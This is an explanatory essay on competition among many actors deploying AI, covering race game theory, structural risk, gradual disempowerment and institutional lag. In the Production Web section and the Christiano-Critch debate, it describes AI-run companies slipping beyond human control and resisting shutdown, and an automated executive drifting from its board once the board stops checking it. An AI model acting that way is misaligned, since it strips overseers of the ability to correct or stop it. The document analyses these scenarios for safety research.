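# Many actors deploying AI at once: competition, disruption and the difficulty of coordinating a response

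## What it means for many actors to deploy AI at once

Companies, governments and private individuals now build and use artificial intelligence (AI) at the same time, each for their own purposes, and nobody is in charge of the whole. Researchers call a situation multipolar when several actors or AI systems hold comparable power and none can impose its will on the rest. In a unipolar situation, one actor or AI system is powerful enough to set the terms for all others. Much of the writing on multipolar AI concerns social coordination, or how people act together through laws, markets, norms, shared facts, institutions and agreements. A society needs these to manage a powerful technology, but competition over AI and the speed of the change it brings could weaken them.

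In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) described the unipolar extreme, a "singleton", as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced. For Bostrom, the appeal of a singleton is that it could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. But a bad singleton could ruin a whole civilisation, because it would have none of the neighbours that today may overtake a badly run state, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model to copy.

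Writers use the term "multipolar" more loosely. The *Multipolar Scenarios* page on the forum LessWrong requires only that no single AI or agent take over the world, so a world with one actor far more powerful than the rest would still qualify. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, counts superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) but not states or companies. It is more useful to test whether several actors, human organisations as well as AI systems, have comparable power, because this directs attention to whether any of them could enforce a rule on the others.

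### Developers and everyone else

"Many actors" can refer to two groups. A small number of developers train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Millions of firms, public bodies and individuals use those models. Diffusion is the term Kilian (2024) and others use for the spread of a technology through a society over time. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian expects businesses and governments to gradually give up some control as they hand over to AI tasks that people used to do.

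The number of laboratories developing frontier AI does not determine how many actors use it. One laboratory could win the race and sell its model to everybody. Banks, hospitals and ministries would then appear to decide independently, but a fault in the model they share could affect all of them at once (a correlated failure). Several laboratories could also compete closely while their governments restricted the resulting models to military use. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, blur the distinction between developers and users, since users with some skill can adapt the models themselves.

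Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a state might gain an advantage by diffusing general AI through its economy, whether or not it led in development. If the technology spread gradually, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, rival states could probably keep up.

Coordination is much easier for the few developers of AI than for its users, because developers know one another, can watch one another and could in principle negotiate, while users can't. Suppose every law firm replaces its trainees with AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal). Each firm saves money and can still hope to hire senior lawyers trained elsewhere. Fifteen years later there are too few senior lawyers, although no firm wanted this and no agreement between AI laboratories would have prevented it.

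AI systems can also harm bystanders. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) distinguishes the companies that develop a system, the people who use it and the members of the public its use affects. Its example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Buyers can punish a company for harm to themselves, but no one in the sale represents bystanders, so companies tend to invest too little in protecting them unless law or regulation makes companies pay for the harm.

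### Why each side races

In a collective action problem, each actor makes the choice that is best for itself, but all of them end up worse off than if they had chosen jointly. The simplest version has two developers, A and B. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to be cautious (test at length, delay a doubtful release) or to race. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

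| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 by being cautious too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being cautious and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, whose position is the same. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious. In this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. A promise of caution from B does not change the result, because A still does best by racing if B keeps the promise.

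The numbers are invented and mostly serve to rank the outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the same warning about a similar matrix, which sets out the reasoning of those who favour a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. The paper then disputes that reasoning. How far real developers face these payoffs is an empirical question.

Askell and colleagues explain where the 5 and the 0 come from for companies. Responsible development takes time and money, because it requires more testing and more research into a system's effects, and sometimes means leaving a lucrative product unbuilt. The company that arrives first can lock in customers and secure scarce hardware, data and talent. But the 5 may be too high. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that they often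 do better. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. The race may also have no finish line, in which case the leader has to keep defending its position.

They list five conditions that make cooperation likelier, and four of these correspond to cells of the table. Larger shared gains from cooperation raise the 3. Smaller losses for a company that holds back while others race raise the 0. A smaller reward for racing while others hold back lowers the 5, and larger shared losses when everyone races lower the 1. The fifth condition is trust between developers, but trust alone doesn't help in the table as it stands, because each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does.

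Each player's expectations of the other matter a great deal once the lone racer's payoff falls below 3. If that payoff is 2 instead of 5 and the others stay the same, A prefers caution if B is cautious (3 against 2) and still prefers racing if B races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, mutual caution and mutual racing, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from caution and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. A therefore does better with caution when *p* is above one half.

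The usual reason for thinking the 5 might fall is that racing endangers the racer too. Suppose that any race, whether one side runs it or both, carries a chance *q* of a catastrophe that leaves everybody with 0. The lone racer's expected payoff is then 5(1 − *q*), which drops below 3 when *q* exceeds 40 per cent. If the catastrophe counts as −5 for everybody, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. People who agree about the logic can therefore disagree about which game is being played, because they differ over how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

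Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to a race for superintelligence between the United States and China. They argue that such a race could provoke a war, end in loss of control over the system, or give whoever controls it enough power to overturn democracy at home, so both states should prefer mutual restraint. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

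Another of their examples shows how restraint can still fail. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers China's success at least as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly concludes that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

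Some players may not regard a race as a bad outcome. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn only 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering a deadlock, and it presents no dilemma by itself because both players do better by racing. The dilemma appears when risk builds up over the whole game. Two developers who always play safe expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. If the chance of disaster is above about 13 per cent, both would do better to play safe throughout, though the unsafe move remains more tempting in every round.

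One industry may face several of these games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on game theory, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, or assurance game. Resolving a prisoner's dilemma requires somebody to change the payoffs, for instance through liability law or fines, while in a stag hunt it can be enough for each side to see reliably that the other is holding back.

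### Structural risk

Both sides lose even though nobody in the table is malicious and no machine malfunctions. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) drew attention to this kind of harm when most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person applies a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed looking further back, at the structural risk that arises from the incentives and relations between actors.

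Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, later coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues regardless of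 which actors carry out its steps.

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structural risk as a way of looking at any risk, rather than as a category separate from accident and misuse. On their account, the Uber crash was partly an accident as well, and it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. A reader of their post objected to the word "accident" because the engineers had decided to put appearances before safety. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on existential risk, Rohin Shah remarked that the word "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. But explaining a crash by incentives need not excuse anyone. An engineer can be both negligent and under pressure, and a regulator who wants fewer crashes has reason to deal with both the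 negligence and the pressure.

AI also affects the structure around it. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of language models that make it easier to mass-produce misinformation. As people lose confidence in what they read online, coordinating a response to a global crisis becomes harder. Kilian emphasizes feedback loops in which competition speeds up the release of AI and the new capabilities intensify the competition. Legislatures, agencies and courts can interrupt such a loop within a country if they have the money and competence, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that no legitimate authority exists above countries to do the same between them.

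### Where the question came from

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many readers to multipolar scenarios, though it gave more space to a single dominant machine. Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 17*, set out the economic argument of the chapter on these scenarios. If cheap substitutes for human workers are introduced rapidly, with little regulation and secure property, wages fall to about the price of the substitute, possibly below what a person needs to live on, and all income goes to the owners of capital. If digital minds draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until resources run short. Grace compared this with the view of the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected smart machines to keep complementing human labour. The early debate therefore already covered deployment across a whole economy, as well as who would build the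 first powerful system.

On 26 January 2015 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held a workshop on the subject in Berkeley. Robin Hanson, an economist who thought multipolar outcomes the likelier ones, helped to run it. Grace's announcement, *Event: Multipolar AI workshop with Robin Hanson* (2015), allowed two to three hours. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* collected the suggestions under three headings: how multipolar worlds arise, what happens in them, and how they could be made safe. Among its questions were these:

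- What might tip the world between a multipolar and a unipolar outcome?
- How would multipolar AI change the nature and severity of violent conflict?
- Can artificial agents make commitments, or monitor them, more effectively than humans can?
- Would selection pressure strongly favour goal-directed agents where many designs are feasible?

Parts of the list are dated. Several entries concern brain emulations (software copies of human brains), and AI that resembles contemporary software is one scenario among others. The four questions above are less dated, and none of them depends on what kind of AI arrives.

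Writers now hold four competing views of the danger. Some think competition gradually removes human control, and others that AI changes society faster than institutions can adjust. Some conclude that only a few actors should control powerful AI, while others reply that it is safer for many actors to have it and that society can adapt. These writers disagree on five questions of fact: how widely powerful AI will spread and whether the spread favours attackers or defenders; whether competition makes developers take more risk; what happens when many AI systems interact; whether institutions and labour markets are keeping up; and whether rivals can agree to slow down or set common rules.

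## The view that competition gradually removes human control

People could lose control of their society even if no AI system rebelled and nobody wanted the outcome. On this view, each company, government and household hands more of its work to AI because it would otherwise fall behind those that do. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. After enough such steps, people depend on systems that can run without them, and they have no practical way to take the work back.

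### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Andrew Critch described the mechanism in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), using the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't matter who fills which role. Whoever is in front chooses the path, the others follow, and the group arrives even if people change places on the way.

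Critch suspects that, for some dangers from AI, correcting or shutting down one system or company may not stop the harmful process, because another will take over its part. Doing so may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete, just as it may be easier to change a group's plan to eat at a restaurant than to talk one friend out of going. He therefore treats the danger as a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested actors to a good collective result.

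Critch's idea is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk, but he focuses on what keeps a process going when somebody disturbs it. One of his examples is the race between AI companies to lower their safety standards. Other processes of this kind are beneficial. For example, Critch supports a proposal to have regulators compete in a market for solutions to AI risks, because that competition could keep pace with the technology.

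### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them. Companies that keep human managers become slower than their rivals, so most of them adopt the software too.

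The most automated companies can make deals faster, and they increasingly trade with one another. Robotic manufacturers and companies in materials, property, construction and utilities form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers receive generous payments when they leave.

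At this stage people have little to complain about, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But banks run by humans are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, leaving auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. Competition law offers no remedy, because it requires evidence of harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies no longer have any reason to please people, and production gradually uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

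Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, coding assistants replace engineers before other software replaces managers. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose influence. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that shutting the companies down would mean civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

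All the versions end in extinction, although the actors and the order of the steps differ. If a government in the first version had protected managers' jobs, software could still have replaced the engineers, and a rival country could still have dismissed its managers. Saving the banks would have achieved little if they survived by automating themselves.

Critch explains this persistence as a control loop, which is feedback that returns a system to its course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Competition rewards fast production and eliminates slow production, no matter who is responsible for it. If one slow human step remains, it delays everything around it, and the reward for bypassing it grows. An observer could therefore predict that work will pass from people to machines, even without knowing which jobs will go first.

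One could also describe the same disaster by listing the many actors who each contributed to it. Critch thinks both descriptions are correct, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. People who focus on the actors will try to give every AI system a strong preference against harming humanity, while those who focus on the process will try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and make dealings between companies more cooperative. Critch considers both remedies arguably necessary, and acknowledges that researchers still have to work out what level of pressure is tolerable in a given industry.

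The variants illustrate the idea but do not test it, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way. They also leave out how much a company loses by keeping people in control, which the argument depends on. If the loss is small, competition may take a very long time to drive such companies out.

### When the process runs fast

In the "flash war" scenario, the danger unfolds in a single day. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In one version, the systems automatically retaliate with everything the country has, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people monitor the systems but have public orders to retaliate if a system reports an attack, so a false report has the same result. People launch the weapons in this version, but both countries still have a policy of answering one threat of annihilation with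 another.

The war's name recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. The war is partly an accident, since more reliable sensors would make it less likely, but distrust between the countries and the lack of any way to de-escalate also contribute. Critch notes that a slower war would give people more chances to make peace.

A fast version of the Production Web takes little more than a year. A company releases free software that can bargain by email, and developers use it to create organisations that run on code and trade in a digital currency. Five exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One builds free houses and gives homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. Governments react more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the organisations seem beneficial. In the second year,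 three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch takes no position on how fast this could happen.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

The Production Web concentrates on companies, which raises the question of why voters, governments and public opinion would not rein them in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. The paper argues that they do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought to function. This need has given people influence even where they had no vote. AI that can replace people would weaken both kinds of influence, and the paper calls the resulting step-by-step loss gradual disempowerment.

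In the economy, wages give companies a reason to produce what people want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Farmers, shippers and baristas bring coffee to people who can pay for it, and those people can pay mainly because they earn wages. If AI does the work, most of the money will no longer go to workers, and companies will have less reason to produce what workers want.

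Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which calculation to make. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to do both kinds of task, and they give several reasons why firms would use it. A company can copy software for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Companies that employ people must also follow labour law and pay social security contributions, which hardly apply to software. Students and firms that expect automation also stop investing in skills that a machine may soon supply, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive.

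States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted educated workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can give their citizens less attention. A government funded by AI profits might behave the same way. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive such revenue. However, its government still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

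Even a dictator needs police and soldiers who will obey. They can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could let a state break up protests before they grew. Competition between states, like competition between firms, encourages replacing people with AI, since a country that relies on human soldiers and administrators may fall behind one that does not.

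The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to sustain them, so those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create, select and pass on ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and occasionally hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, now show similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The persona did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

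AI could also offer affection, patience and advice that many people find hard to get from one another. People would have good reasons to accept it, and those who declined might be cut off as more of social life took place through AI. Society would have little time to learn to recognise new forms of manipulation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what governments do. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. GDP could keep growing in both cases.

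### How loss in one system spreads to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which one social system may correct another, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, can also do damage. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have a similar motive to seek favourable laws and make AI more socially acceptable, and they would have growing profits to spend on doing so.

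A remedy can also shift the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can then buy what they need without working, but they depend on the government's payments, and it no longer relies on their taxes. If it later becomes corrupt or oppressive, they will have less power to resist it. Something similar could happen if a state tried to protect its citizens from manipulative AI content, since it would gain more control over what they read and hear.

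The more profit companies lose under a rule that requires human decisions, the more they gain by evading it, which fits Critch's control loop. A country that keeps the rule may also fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps that need international agreement to work, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole.

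### Is this a failure of alignment?

An AI system is aligned with someone when it does what that person wants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that the companies in the Production Web plainly aren't aligned with their owners. He argued that a company that served its shareholders could automate, trade and invest just as fast as one that valued production for its own sake, and then give them the proceeds. It would also work to secure food and oxygen if they ran short. An aligned chief executive who saw disaster coming would tell the board. Christiano concluded that if the owners die while their companies thrive, the AI running those companies is misaligned with them in the ordinary sense, and that the way to prevent this is to make AI systems do what their users want.

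He had examined a more general form of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so the second player can't have one. The assumption about AI is that a group of people could do whatever an unaligned system with similar resources could do to gain influence over the long-run future. If an unaligned AI would buy computing power and build factories, people could have their own AI do the same and decide later what to use them for. They would then keep roughly the share of influence they started with.

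Christiano considered an investor who saves 95 per cent of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while investors on average save and reinvest 99 per cent. His rough estimate was that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income saved. In that case, the investor's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and their share falls by 31 per cent.

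The result is very different if human needs are expensive. The wealth of an investor who could save only 50 per cent would grow about 105-fold, leaving the investor with roughly 1 per cent of the original share. Christiano thinks the cost of meeting human needs is very low. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought that coordinating to protect human values could be costly in the early years, when rivals were competing hardest.

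Critch gives the example of a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that the company still does what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop. Critch calls this a failure of bargaining between the boards. He also treats alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against rounding "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned". A system that makes the right decision 99.99 per cent of the time has practically no chance of making a million right decisions in a row. This is alarming only if errors build up without correction, but the boards have given up the meetings they used to correct them.

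Christiano answered that an executive who pleases the board with each decision, while drifting from what the board really wants, is a central example of misalignment. He and Critch were to some extent using the word differently, but they also disagreed about what researchers should work on. Christiano expected more from better alignment techniques, which would make checking easier, while Critch expected more from better ways for companies and countries to bargain.

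They also disagreed about who would win the competition. Critch imagined two countries with rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction puts efficient business first and helps its country pull ahead. The other country then tolerates a similar faction of its own. Each advance is too small to prompt the leaders to negotiate. Christiano asked why the faction would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also save and invest. Critch replied that the easiest way for them to gain influence would often be to copy the faction or invest in it. That explains how the faction's methods could spread once it had a lead, but not fully how it got the lead.

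Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term effects of AI, objected on political grounds that a few large powers controlled much of the world economy in 2021 and could coerce companies and smaller countries. If their AI advisers were honest enough to warn of human extinction, their leaders would have every reason to prevent it. Shulman accepted that this could change if AI allowed small firms and countries to match the superpowers. Critch was not persuaded. He put the chance that competition between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, against at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power. Kulveit and colleagues report that by 2024 he gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. These figures are personal judgements, not the results of a model.

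The strategy-stealing assumption also has gaps. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, pointed out in reply to Christiano that people make mistakes, and that an AI that defers to them will repeat their mistakes while an unaligned rival takes advantage. People may also be unable to understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that users need not choose the strategy themselves, because they could tell an AI to make money and keep them in control of the company and its profits. But he conceded that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, and that others might not try to align their systems even if researchers knew how.

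An aligned company serves its owners, and many people own little or nothing. If their labour loses its value, they will depend on the generosity of owners or on a government that no longer needs them. Ownership may not be secure either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. Christiano's objection is therefore stronger against the scenario in which companies turn on their own shareholders than against the claim that most people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

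### Would people resist?

More recently, Jedlička (2026) objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* only make matters worse, and that the paper leaves out the feedback by which societies notice a danger and react to it. He made the same objection to an account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses.

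Jedlička points to earlier resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded protection against the use of AI. AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects disputes between people who earn their living from AI companies and people who have lost work or independence to AI. AI companions could deepen the division, since some users would grow attached to them and others would resent the intrusion.

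People may act well before AI is capable of taking over. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and can cause the failure they feared. A belief that AI is about to become uncontrollable could instead prevent that outcome, by provoking a strong enough reaction. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of break in social life, caused by the expectation that a technological threshold is near.

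Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance, arguing that businesses would use their wealth to influence opinion and that AI-equipped security forces could suppress unrest. But those forces would have to exist first. While governments still depend on human police and companies on human staff, strikes and protests give the public leverage, and the paper does not show that people would fail to use it in time. The difficulty is that this leverage is greatest early on, when AI is bringing visible benefits and the harm is hard to see. Even the revolts of the Luddites and the Swing rioters, who could see their livelihoods disappearing, often had only a short-lived direct effect, as Jedlička acknowledges.

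He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States govern AI differently and will probably adopt it at different speeds. These differences could persist, since early choices can last, as when Parliament settled Britain's dispute over railway gauges in 1846. But they would protect people only where a strict country could keep its rules despite competition. In Critch's version with automated banks, the countries also begin with different rules, and competition gradually weakens the stricter ones.

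Jedlička presents his mechanisms as widening the range of possible futures, not as a forecast. Some of his paths still end in disempowerment, and he accepts that society might follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest suddenly interrupts it. His criticism weakens the claim that the process is hard to stop, but leaves open how strong the competitive pressure is.

### What the view predicts

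If Critch is right, companies that let AI act without human approval would take business from similar companies that require it. Boards would abandon checks they would rather keep, and say that their competitors left them no choice. A rule that protects human work in one company or country would mostly move automation elsewhere and do little to reduce the total. Jobs would disappear in a different order in different places, but the general trend toward automation would be the same.

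Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of their three systems. For the economy, these include the separate shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. For culture, researchers could track how much widely read or watched material comes mainly from AI, and how many people form close relationships with it. For states, they could examine how complex laws have become, how far courts and security forces rely on AI, and whether elections and other democratic procedures still change policy.

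A period of rising wages would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. A falling labour share would not prove them right either, since Christiano could accept that fall and still expect automated companies to pay their owners and follow new instructions.

Attempts to reverse course would provide better evidence. If boards and governments can take decisions back from AI without losing much, the competitive pressure is weaker than Critch supposes. If those that try keep losing markets or influence and then give up, his account gains support. Lasting restrictions in a country that remained prosperous and secure would support Jedlička's account of a more open future.

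## The view that AI changes society faster than institutions can adjust

Boards and governments can take decisions back from AI only if they notice a problem while there is still time to act. Some writers doubt that they will notice in time, because they think the main danger is speed. They argue that even if no company or country were racing and every AI system did exactly what its user asked, millions of people using AI could change the world faster than legislatures, courts and voters can respond.

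### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that all the inventions and discoveries made between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

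MacAskill and Moorhouse think that progress at this pace is more likely than not once AI can do the work of human researchers, unless countries agree to slow down. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year developers run models about ten times more efficiently and have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on.

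They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. That figure allows for discoveries becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment as well, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

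The margin is large, but it depends on AI being able to do most of researchers' work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug trials and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. An invention also has to reach people before it can disrupt their lives, and writers who expect AI to spread slowly think this will take decades.

### Why institutions would fall behind

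MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought, discussion and lawmaking do not. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, only sooner. They compare asymmetric acceleration to living through the last century with everybody awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, so that people faced the same new weapons and political movements with a tenth of the time to understand them.

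Official timetables add to the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. In 2020 it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the notice rule may be one reason for the wait. If technology moved ten times faster, those 15 days would bring as much technical change as 150 days do now, and the three years it might take to pass a law would bring as much as thirty years do now.

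Legislators already face a milder version of this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Some rules for AI developers apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers a question. A model below the threshold may therefore be more capable than the people who wrote the rule expected.

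*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI that acts physically, distinguishes three kinds of lag. Observational lag occurs when officials lack the data to see what is happening to jobs. Institutional lag occurs when they have the data but take years to change a rule or fund retraining. Distributive lag occurs when help reaches workers long after their wages or hours have fallen. Quicker laws would not remove all of these delays. Better statistics would let officials see the problem earlier, but would not by themselves get support to anyone faster.

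The same change may also do more harm when it happens faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of the "China Shock", the rapid growth of Chinese imports that put many American manufacturing workers out of work. Some economists argue that the speed of the change made the damage worse. If an occupation shrinks over thirty years, many of its workers can retire and young people can choose other careers, but if it shrinks over five, most of its workers have to look for new jobs at the same time.

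MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that fast progress would require people to make important and sometimes irreversible decisions with too little time to learn from mistakes. Fast progress could also bring longer lives and great wealth, and they do not claim that it would be worse overall than slow progress.

### Competition and public reasoning at high speed

Institutions can fall behind even without a race, but rapid growth would make competition more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some technologies to speed up growth while increasing the risk of disaster. Careful countries would then face pressure to relax their rules, much as in Critch's stories.

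Reckless countries could gain ground even if careful ones kept their rules. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the reckless one grows twice as fast as the careful one. If they grow at 2 and 1 per cent a year, the reckless country produces 52 per cent of their combined output after ten years. If they grow at 20 and 10 per cent, it produces 70 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a careful country can fall further behind when growth is fast.

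New weapons could also make extortion easier. A group that does not care whether its own members survive can credibly threaten to release an engineered virus, while a government that values its citizens' lives can't. But AI could make some agreements easier to reach. Two rivals could give their secrets to AI negotiators that report only the final deal and then delete everything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "epistemic disruption" for AI's effects on how people form beliefs. AI could cheaply produce arguments tailored to each person, and these could persuade many people of falsehoods. People might protect themselves by distrusting all unfamiliar arguments, but then they would also reject sound ones, including good advice from AI. In a period of rapid discovery, they could ignore new findings that ought to change their plans.

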